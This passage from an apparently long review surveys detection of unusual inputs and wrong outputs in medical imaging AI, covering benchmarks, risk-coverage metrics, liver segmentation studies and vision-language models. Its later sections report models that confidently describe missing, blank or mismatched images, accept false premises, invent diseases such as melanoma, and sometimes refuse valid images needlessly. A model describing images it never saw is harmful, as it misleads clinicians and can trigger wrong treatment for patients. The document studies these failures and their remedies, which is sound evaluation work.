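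The choice of healthy scan mattered. Random scans didn't help, the most similar ones gave only about 35%, and moderately similar ones worked best. Kainz and colleagues suggest that the difference from a very similar scan may be too subtle for the model, while a very different scan leads it to mark normal anatomy. The method lowered one larger model's score from 36.3% to 31.8%, so it isn't a general fix. It also often missed lesions that covered less than 5% of the image, much as the reconstruction methods missed small tumours.

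On chest X-rays, WALDO raised the same Qwen model's score only from 18.7% to 22.3%. Kainz and colleagues think this is partly because the size and shape of the heart vary so much among healthy people that a comparison can flag a large but normal heart as readily as it flags disease. They also point to overlapping ribs and vessels and to diseases without clear edges, but they didn't test how much each factor contributes.

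*GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026) lets a model work more like a radiologist at a screen. The model can zoom, change the contrast, compare the left and right halves of the brain, and search medical papers and images. After each step, it can continue or stop. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system reached 58.2% mAP@30 and named the right disease first in 34.9% of cases.

| System on NOVA | mAP@30 | Right diagnosis first |
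|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, original test | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, original test | 37.7% | 22.4% |
| BrReMark | 33.1% | 10.4% |
| WALDO with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | Not tested |
| GAZE with Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 34.9% |

The diagnosis figures aren't strictly comparable, because the original test supplied an expert's description, while GAZE had to work from the image. Alim and colleagues write that GAZE used the image alone, but their instructions to the model also included the clinical history. They also wrote their own code for mAP because the original code isn't public.

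The tools seem to help with rare diseases in particular. For conditions with at most three cases in the dataset, the share of scans with an IoU above 0.3 rose from 17% to 58%. Part of this gain comes from technical errors, which left 308 scans without an answer in the run without tools, compared with 13 in the full run. This comparison counts those scans as misses. mAP@30, which leaves out failed runs, still rose from 23.9% to 58.2%. Tools made little difference for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely used them. The Gemini 3 Flash results are from March and April 2026, so newer models may well do better.

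### Finding an abnormality and knowing that it is unfamiliar

GAZE's results weaken the claim that AI can't find diseases it has hardly seen, but they don't show that it can tell when a disease is unfamiliar, which is what an OOD detector is for. In one of Alim and colleagues' cases, for example, the patient had MELAS, a rare genetic disorder that causes stroke-like episodes. Without a literature search, a Qwen model drew a good box around the damaged area (IoU 0.68) but diagnosed glioblastoma, a brain tumour that is much better known than MELAS. With the search, it correctly changed the diagnosis to MELAS but moved the box to where the retrieved papers described the damage, and the IoU fell to 0.05.

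The first answer is more worrying for a hospital, because a doctor who checks the box and finds it right may trust the diagnosis too. An OOD detector should have warned that the lesion didn't fit any disease the model was trained on, but NOVA doesn't test for such a warning. Every scan in it has an abnormality, and a model gets no credit for answering "I don't recognise this".

Reliability scores for the boxes don't fill this gap either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Decision Learning*, found that predicted boxes on rare diseases can move when someone rewords the question or slightly rotates the scan. They therefore run the model on the original scan and seven altered versions, and give each box the score

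0.6 × (1 + number of altered versions with a matching box) / 8 + 0.4 × average IoU of the matches

A box that reappears in five versions with an average IoU of 0.7 scores 0.73, and one that reappears once with an IoU of 0.4 scores 0.31. The score can help remove boxes drawn around nothing. But a bright lesion from an unseen disease may produce a box as stable as an ordinary tumour's, so a high score doesn't mean that the model was trained on that disease.

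A direct test would mix images of rare and common diseases from the same scanners, prompt the model to flag unfamiliar cases, and compute the AUROC of its answers. Choosing the cases would be difficult with commercial models, because a disease that is rare in hospitals may still appear in the training data, for example in textbooks. Bercea and colleagues note that the developers don't disclose this data, which may include some of the Eurorad cases.

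## Detecting unusual inputs versus detecting wrong outputs

In the MELAS case, the disease was unfamiliar and the model's first diagnosis was wrong. These two problems often occur together, but not always. OOD detection looks for unusual inputs, while failure detection looks for wrong outputs, whatever the cause. The table gives an example of each combination, mostly from the segmentation benchmark of Zenk and colleagues:

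| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | A sharp chest film from the usual machine, which the model correctly labels "pleural effusion" | A kidney CT scan like those in the training set, on which the model marks masses outside the kidneys |
| Unusual input | A scan from a new hospital, which the model outlines well | A prostate MRI scan taken with a coil in the rectum, which no training scan had, and a badly wrong outline |

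A perfect OOD detector would flag both scans in the bottom row, so it would reject a good outline from the new hospital and accept a bad outline of the kidneys. A perfect failure detector would flag the kidney and prostate scans and accept the other two, which is what the hospital wants. But developers test failure detectors mostly on ordinary errors, so nobody knows how well they work on inputs like the prostate scan.

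An output can also count as correct and still mislead, such as "cognitively normal" for the stroke patients in OpenMIBOOD. Only an OOD detector is designed to flag those scans.

### Risk-coverage curves

Failure detection involves a trade-off, because a system that abstains more often makes fewer errors but also does less work. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. Coverage is the share of images for which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

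selective risk = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose a model reads ten films, and we sort them by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest. The model is wrong on the fourth, ninth and tenth.

| Films accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is 0.14, compared with 0.06 if the three errors had the lowest confidence and 0.30 on average if confidence were random.

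Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In the example, the error on the fourth film accounts for 78% of the AURC. Selective risk also rises when coverage falls from 80% to 50%, even though the same single error is accepted at both levels. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all the images instead of only the accepted ones, which gives 10% at both levels. This substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Selective risk is still more useful to a doctor with an accepted result, because it is the chance that such a result is wrong.

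An outline is rarely entirely right or wrong, so Zenk and colleagues define its risk as 1 minus its Dice score. They give an example of four outlines with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the confidence scores of the first two is a much worse mistake than swapping those of the last two, but both swaps lower the rank correlation by the same amount. AURC rises from 0.335 for the correct order to 0.435 after the first swap, but only to 0.336 after the second.

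In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) measured how segmentation accuracy changes when the least confident cases are excluded. They trained models on CT scans of 103 patients with treated liver cancer and tested them on 118 scans from other hospitals, mostly of untreated tumours. Their confidence score was the average softmax probability inside the predicted tumour, or zero if the model found no tumour. The best model's average Dice score was 0.366 on all scans, 0.516 on the most confident 70% and 0.627 on the most confident half. Its share of complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2% and then to zero.

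Removing just the 22 scans in which the model had found no tumour produced some of that gain, raising the average Dice score to 0.450. All 22 were known to contain a tumour, so these errors were easy to spot, but in a clinic an empty outline could also mean that the patient has no tumour.

### The case for detecting errors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that many papers on OOD detection present their detectors as a way to catch a classifier's errors, but test whether the detectors can recognise images from another dataset. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images even if the classifier gets them wrong, and penalises it for accepting unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right.

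This distinction matters in a hospital because wrong answers can harm patients, while rejecting correctly read images only adds work for staff. In the liver tumour study, every test scan came from a different hospital than the training scans, so a perfect OOD detector could reasonably have flagged all 118, including those with good outlines.

Jaeger and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, including one of lymph node tissue, using familiar images, damaged images, new variants of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. On tissue from a new hospital, a transformer with softmax confidence had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) of 0.063, compared with 0.095 for the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging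 over dropout runs raised the softmax AURC to 0.304, so the two versions of softmax confidence aren't interchangeable.

Scores designed for OOD detection did best when the new classes clearly differed from the known ones. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage vanished when the new classes resembled the known ones, except on one dataset of house numbers. Their table is slightly more favorable to the Mahalanobis distance, which also beat softmax confidence on a set of small photographs (0.219 against 0.238, where lower is better). But it did much worse on wildlife photographs (0.360 against 0.267).

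They recommend AURC because it also takes the model's accuracy into account. Bernhardt and colleagues consider this a drawback, since an accurate model can have a low (good) AURC even if its confidence score is no better than another model's at finding errors. They use AUROC instead, with right and wrong answers as the two classes. AUROC is better for comparing scores on one model, and AURC is better for choosing between complete systems. On two photograph datasets, for example, the ConfidNet score had a better AUROC for errors than dropout, but dropout had a lower AURC because it made the classifier more accurate.

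### The case for detecting shifts

The main argument for OOD detection is that validation doesn't measure how well the diagnostic model or the failure detector performs on inputs unlike those in the validation set. If a hospital has tested both only on adults, it doesn't know how often the model is wrong about children or how many of those errors the detector would catch. Even if the model is right about the first few children, the hospital has little reason to rely on it for the next.

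OOD detectors are also easier to set up because they don't need examples of errors. A developer can compute a distance score from the training images and choose a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. Choosing a threshold for failure detection requires examples of both successes and failures from the place where the model will run. Bennett and colleagues, who tested a liver model in use at a cancer centre, say that finding failures by hand is impractical at scale. Only about 3% of the outlines in their main test set were failures, so collecting 100 failures would mean checking roughly 3,000 scans. They add that an update to the model may make the threshold less accurate, and staff would then have to start again.

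Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* how much detecting unusual inputs can differ from detecting wrong outputs. Their main model sorts fetal ultrasound images into four standard views, such as the brain and the femur. They also trained networks to identify the scanner, the image type and the mother's weight group, then computed uncertainty scores from all four kinds. They trained 160 networks in total, with five random starts for each of eight uncertainty methods on each task.

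The scanner networks were consistently best at recognising images from two other collections, one of them made in Africa with less advanced machines. But when the main model skipped images based on these networks' uncertainty, it was less accurate on the remaining images than when it used its own uncertainty. This is probably because an unfamiliar scanner doesn't make every image hard to read.

The scanner networks' warning was still useful because the main model's accuracy fell on both outside collections. Wong and colleagues recommend OOD detection for noticing when a hospital's images have changed enough to justify retraining, and failure detection for deciding which patients to refer to a clinician. This division seems right for mild shifts like these. But when a knee X-ray is sent to a chest model, detecting the unusual input also detects a wrong output, because every possible answer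 is wrong.

### Nine confidence scores on medical images

In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether more elaborate scores detect a medical classifier's errors better than softmax confidence does. They compared nine scores, including softmax confidence, dropout, ensembles and two scores based on the network's features. They used six datasets, covering colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs.

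No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but weren't consistently better at finding the remaining errors. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out three scores that took a lot of computation to train, and reached the same conclusion.

Softmax confidence was hard to beat but not especially good. The AUROC for errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct answers, the scores missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. Three of the datasets used images of only 28 by 28 pixels, and the breast ultrasound test set had only about 156 images. The study is good evidence against assuming that a complicated score is better, but it can't rule out that one is better for a particular task.

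Better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and accuracy, needn't help either. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give identical answers to 10,000 images. Each image has a different probability x of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1:

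| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.1x | 0.45 | 0.82 |

When an image has a 20% chance of a correct answer, model 1 reports 20% confidence and model 2 reports 92%. Model 2 is far too confident, but it ranks the images in the same order as model 1, so it finds errors equally well. Even model 1, which is almost perfectly calibrated, can't detect failures perfectly, because when an answer has a 50% chance of being right, no confidence threshold can determine whether it is.

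Rounding can change the order of the images, though. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so those images can't be ranked against each other. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this lowered one transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Some published comparisons may therefore have made softmax confidence look worse than it is. Using 64-bit numbers mostly solves the problem.

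### Segmentation

The evidence that another score is better is stronger for segmentation. Zenk and colleagues compared failure detectors on outlines of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lung damage from Covid. Most of the test sets included a shift, such as new hospitals or scanner brands. The kidney set had no shift, but the model still failed on many of its scans.

Pairwise Dice from five networks, which measures how closely their outlines agree, was the best method on every dataset. Pairwise Dice from dropout runs was a close second. On the kidney and Covid scans, the best method's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with average entropy. A network trained to predict the Dice score directly often came third, but did worse on the Covid and prostate scans. The prostate set had only 26 training scans, which may partly explain this.

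The Mahalanobis distance was not among the best methods for detecting bad outlines, but it came first on most datasets when Zenk and colleagues used the same scores to detect shifted scans. The images and segmentation models were the same in both tests, so this is clear evidence that a good OOD detector can be a mediocre failure detector. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings.

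### A liver model in clinical use

Zenk and colleagues trained their models for the benchmark, whereas Bennett and colleagues studied a liver model already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The model was trained on 2,840 CT scans and had an average Dice score of 0.97 in an earlier evaluation. Bennett and colleagues used 400 scans from routine care to set thresholds, another 400 for an internal test, and 100 from outside institutions for an external test. The external scans came from 69 sites in seven countries, and each scan came from a different patient.

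Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology rated every test outline from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if most of them rated it 3 or less, meaning that it needed major editing on at least 10% of the slices showing the liver. The most common failure was leaving out part of the left lobe of an enlarged liver. Other failures involved large cysts, extensive metastases or a swollen stomach.

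Only 13 of the 400 internal outlines and five of the 100 external ones were failures. The table gives the AUROC for finding them, with 95% intervals:

| Score | Internal test, 13 failures | External test, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.64 (0.45–0.80) | 0.60 (0.31–0.95) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 (0.36–0.76) | 0.47 (0.19–0.81) |
| Energy | 0.55 (0.35–0.75) | 0.37 (0.16–0.56) |
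| Ensemble uncertainty | 0.78 (0.59–0.93) | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 (0.83–0.97) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) |

At the threshold chosen beforehand, the team's own method, pairwise surface Dice, caught all 13 internal and five external failures, while softmax confidence caught seven and two, respectively. Pairwise surface Dice also flagged about 46 acceptable internal outlines and 22 external ones. At MD Anderson, someone would have had to check about 59 outlines to find the 13 failures, rather than 400.

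The perfect sensitivity is much less certain than it looks because there were so few failures. Bennett and colleagues report an interval of 1.00 to 1.00, but they obtained it by resampling the same scans, and a method that caught every failure in the original sample will also catch every failure in each resample. A standard exact calculation gives an interval of 75% to 100% for 13 out of 13 and 48% to 100% for five out of five. The method's advantage over softmax confidence is still convincing, but its advantage over ordinary pairwise Dice isn't, since the two didn't differ significantly in sensitivity and the test of their AUROCs had little statistical power.

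The definition of failure also changed during the study. For the scans used to set thresholds, a single radiologist judged the outlines and called 13% of them failures. The same radiologist called 10% of the internal and 12% of the external test outlines failures, but the other readers often disagreed. Setting the threshold by a stricter standard probably helped the method catch every failure but also caused more false alarms.

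### Why softmax confidence can be good at one task and bad at the other

Softmax confidence was close to chance on near-OOD images in OpenMIBOOD, yet Bernhardt and colleagues found it hard to beat at detecting errors. These results are compatible. Suppose a hospital has 100 images, and the model gives low confidence to 21 of them (all numbers made up):

| Image | Total | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
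| Usual, right answer | 60 | 6 |
| Usual, wrong answer | 10 | 8 |
| Unusual, right answer | 20 | 2 |
| Unusual, wrong answer | 10 | 5 |

Low confidence flags 13 of the 20 wrong answers (65%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%), which makes it a useful failure detector with an AUROC of about 0.78. It flags 7 of the 30 unusual images (23%) and 14 of the 70 usual ones (20%), so its AUROC as an OOD detector is 0.52.

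Low confidence is a useful sign of an error, because a classifier makes many of its ordinary errors on images that fall between two classes. But Li and colleagues are right that low confidence isn't the same as unfamiliarity. High confidence on a correctly read image from a new scanner counts as a miss in an OOD benchmark but as a success in failure detection.

This doesn't explain the poor result in the liver study, where the task was also to find errors. The more likely problem is how the software combined the confidence of millions of voxels into one number. Bennett and colleagues don't describe this step, but an average over the whole scan would barely change if the segmentation missed a piece of liver. Kutlu and colleagues averaged only inside the predicted tumour, and for the best model their score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Dice score. The failures in their study were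 also much more obvious, often with no tumour found at all. Even so, the method worked poorly for their transformer, whose highest tumour probability averaged about 0.98 on scans where it missed the tumour completely.

An OOD score can help with the remaining danger, a confident wrong answer on an unusual image. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if it passes two thresholds, one on an OOD score and one on softmax confidence. They tested this on everyday photographs. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score lowered the AURC from 0.098 to 0.077 when the test included far-OOD images, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 when it included near-OOD images.

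Those figures are optimistic because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. With thresholds chosen this way, adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a separate experiment, the team chose thresholds using one set of foreign images and tested them on another. They measured F1, which is high when the system accepts most of the ID images that the classifier gets right and little else. F1 was 24.4 with softmax confidence alone, 24.9 with the OOD score alone and 26.0 with both. It would have been 31.9 with the best thresholds for the new images, so the choice of thresholds lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

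A second score is also unlikely to help much with unseen diseases. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine detectors on 13 types of network, using new classes chosen to differ from the familiar ones in content but as little as possible in appearance. Many of the modern detectors had no practical benefit for recognising the new classes or finding the classifier's errors.

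## How general multimodal models handle invalid images

A general vision-language model such as GPT-5 or Claude answers in text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. If someone uploads a knee X-ray and asks about the lungs, the model can reply that the image shows a knee. In principle, that would make a separate detector for invalid images unnecessary.

The wording of a question often hints at the answer. A doctor who asks "Where is the nodule?" implies that there is one. The model can therefore write a plausible answer without using the image, and that answer will read just like one based on the image.

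### Finding the image that doesn't belong

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise an image of the wrong kind when the prompt asks them to look for one. A model receives a grid of four or nine medical images and has to find the one that doesn't match, for example because it has the wrong modality, body part, view or orientation. If all the images match, as they do in 705 of the 1,880 tasks, the model has to say so. The best of 17 models, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert.

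Many models were much worse at recognising that nothing was wrong:

| Reader | Accuracy with an odd image | Accuracy when all match |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |

A gate that behaved like the middle three would reject most good studies. Results also depend on the answer format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right description of the odd image from a list in 75.3% of cases but wrote an acceptable description itself in only 29.7%.

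The grids only partly reflect input checking in a hospital, where the expected image type is known and the system checks one image at a time. That is probably easier than comparing nine images. On the four-image grids that focus on anatomy and view, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 84.0%, well below the roughly 98% that specialist view classifiers reach on their own task. Most of the commercial models were small, fast versions, so these results may not apply to the strongest models of the same generation.

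### Images too damaged to read

Doctors will usually ask a model for a diagnosis rather than a quality check. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) asked models whether images were normal or diseased and counted how often the responses flagged poor image quality. They took 200 images each from brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray collections, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. The strongly distorted versions were meant to be ungradable. On average, the models flagged 19.4% of the strongly distorted MRI images, 12.8% of the OCT images and 11.5% of the X-rays.

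The averages make the models look worse than they were because they include rotated scans, which a radiologist can usually read by turning them back. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI images with strong noise but none with strong rotation. The other models tested were GPT-4o, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

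The prompt made a large difference. When the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer with only a category, such as "normal" or "diseased", it flagged 5.1% of one set of badly distorted MRI images. When it could answer freely, it flagged 62.9%. Restricting the answer to two labels leaves the model, like a classifier, with no "none of these" option.

Cheng and colleagues also used 100 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded as ungradable. MedGemma flagged 78% of them, the highest share of any model tested. But its accuracy fell by 41% on flawed but readable photographs, possibly because it also flagged many of those, which counted as errors in the study.

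### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. Later papers also use the term for answers about blank or unrelated images.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, across questions in 20 categories, not all medical. With the extra instructions that benchmarks commonly use, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

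The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model invented diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore trigger an urgent referral for a healthy patient.

Without images, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks. Guessing explains part of that, since random answers to yes-or-no questions are right about half the time. But on a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images, compared with 20% by chance and 61.5% with the images. It did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Benchmark designers who use such a prompt to find questions that don't need the image will therefore miss some.

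### Swapping the X-ray

Another test is to keep the question and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Where the question asked about a finding, they then swapped the film for another patient's. If the new film has the opposite label, a correct answer should change. If it has the same label, the answer should stay the same. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed:

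| System | Same label | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label changed. The first three models responded to the label but kept about half of the answers that became wrong with the new film. They may not have taken those answers from the text, because a model that misreads the new film will also fail to change its answer. The RAD-DINO classifier never received the question and still kept 40%.

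Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the films with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 questions about the cat but only 840 about the noise. When Gemma, MedGemma or Qwen did answer, they always answered "no". Although a cat photograph shows no pneumothorax, a doctor would take that "no" as a finding about the patient.

Much of this does not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A medical language model that received only the text scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, outscoring two of the five multimodal models.

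### False premises and rare anatomy

Models can also fail on a valid image when the question assumes something the image contradicts. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions written by radiologists. Each question has five possible answers, one of which rejects the false assumption, and choosing any other counts as a silent failure. Claude Opus 4.7 failed silently on 22.0% of these questions, GPT-5.5 on 36.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst of 16 models, on 62.8%. A radiologist who had not helped write the questions failed on 5.8%.

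These rates may be too optimistic for everyday use, where questions don't come with a refusal option. Another result from the same study suggests that such an option helps. When the team gradually blurred and then removed the images from 300 ordinary questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1%. Random guessing would give about 20%, so the model was probably choosing the refusal option instead.

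Models can also describe typical anatomy instead of what a valid image shows. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, asked 25 models simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the rare ones, at 43.9%, compared with 83.0% for medical students. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered in 96% of cases that there were two separate kidneys.

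The questions deliberately target features for which the textbook answer is wrong, so relying on expectations lowers the score, but the students lost only about eight points. The models also rarely expressed uncertainty. When "Unsure" was available, leading models chose it for 2.5% of the rare images and 3.1% of the typical ones. Most models scored 4 to 14 points higher when the prompt mentioned rare variants. Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 25.0%, and one with over a hundred times as many parameters scored 25.9%.

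This weakness differs from poor localisation of rare brain disease, which better tools have partly overcome, because counting kidneys requires no specialist knowledge.

### Why models answer anyway

Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore the image because the text is often enough to predict the answer, though they haven't tested this mechanism directly. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express the idea mathematically. The best model that ignores the image has an average training loss that exceeds the lowest possible loss by

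I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the entropy. The difference measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common, the image can add at most 0.69. If the answer is "yes" 95% of the time, the image can add at most 0.20, so the model gains little in training from using it.

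Their second explanation is that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so training doesn't determine how the model should respond to one. They propose that the model answers as if it had seen a typical image for the question. Images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy, so the typical image is often abnormal, which would explain the bias towards disease.

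The experiments support the second explanation better. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images raised its mirage rate on invalid images from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images to the training set eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate on wrong images was still 91.6%. Training with a loss that directly rewarded the model for favouring the right image left the mirage rate near its original level.

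### A self-check prompt or a separate detector

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a detector that checks whether the image fits the question before the system releases an answer. It uses CLIP, a separate image–text model, to compare the two. At each layer of CLIP, the software finds the ten patches of the image that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. With the right image, this average should rise towards the later layers. The detector combines four numbers:

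0.5 × final image–text similarity + 0.25 × late-layer average + 0.15 × rise from early to late layers + 0.1 × slope

A fuller version adds a check for blank images and asks the vision-language model itself whether the image fits. The team tested both versions on ten sets of questions, half of them medical. Each question came with the right image, a wrong one from the same collection, a wrong one from another, or a black rectangle.

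They report mirages as a share of all inputs, so even a model that never declines can't exceed 75%. The table converts their results to shares of invalid images answered and valid images refused. The refusal figures are upper limits, because they count every remaining error as a needless refusal:

| Model | Ordinary prompt: invalid answered | Self-check prompt: invalid answered / valid refused | Full detector: invalid answered / valid refused |
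|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% / 3% | 8% / 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% / 2% | 9% / 28% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% / 2% | 9% / 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% / 31% | 8% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% / 18% | 8% / 37% |

For the three strongest models here, asking for a check removes most mirages and causes almost no needless refusals. The detector removes about half or more of the remaining mirages but may refuse a quarter of the valid images. Gemma 3 4B can't check itself reliably, so it needs the detector. The two methods have different refusal rates, so the table doesn't show which would work better at the same rate.

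A prompt can make a model decline invalid images more often without mentioning image quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model declined in 12% of cases, and in 72% when the prompt told it to describe the visible features first. The same prompt improved its diagnoses on intact images, so the increase wasn't simply due to a general tendency to decline.

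The detector's main medical weakness is chest X-rays. In one collection, its basic score was no better than chance (AUROC 0.497) at telling the right film from another chest film. When a question makes sense for any chest film, as many do, neither the image nor the question can show that the film belongs to another patient, so a hospital would have to check the patient's identity in the file header.

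### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues instead fill the gap in the training data. They first train the part of the model that connects images to language, teaching it to match each question with its image. They then fine-tune the language part on each question four times, once with the right image and three times with a blank or wrong one, for which the correct response is to decline.

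They trained ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds. The mirage rate on invalid images fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were as follows:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, other collection: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same collection: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
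| Right image: needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The rate of needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in their random seed. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid images. Developers can reduce needless refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut them from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the mirage rate rose from about 6% to 10.3%.

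The training also had some effect on how the model handled poor-quality images, although it didn't target image quality. The same version's refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as valid images were made blurrier. That is the right direction, but a hospital would still need to test whether the model refuses at the point where a doctor can no longer read the image.

They also compared this version with prompts and a separate gate on 500 questions:

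| Method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages on invalid images | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that allows declining | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt that checks the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate image–text gate | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Training to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |

The gate and the training stop mirages about equally well, but the trained model answered more valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%). Unlike a gate, which can only withhold answers, training can also improve them. The prompts probably don't cause as many needless refusals in the strongest models, since Miah and colleagues found very few when those models checked themselves.

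The most recent models in these tests include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, and stronger ones have come out since. Stronger models may reduce the problem, since the mirage rate of unmodified Qwen2.5-VL models fell from 45.0% to 28.1% between the smallest and largest versions tested. But Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version can have a higher mirage rate than an older one, so a hospital should repeat the blank-image and wrong-image tests after every update. If the hospital uses a commercial model that it can't retrain, a self-check prompt is the obvious first step. A separate gate is worth its extra refusals mainly when a person can promptly read the images it rejects.

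## From score to decision

An OOD score can help a patient only after someone has chosen the threshold beyond which the system withholds its output and decided who reviews the flagged images.

### What a threshold costs

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the detector on good images and choose the score that 95% of them stay below. Suppose a hospital does this and then processes 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, with a detector whose FPR@95 is 0.25:

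| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

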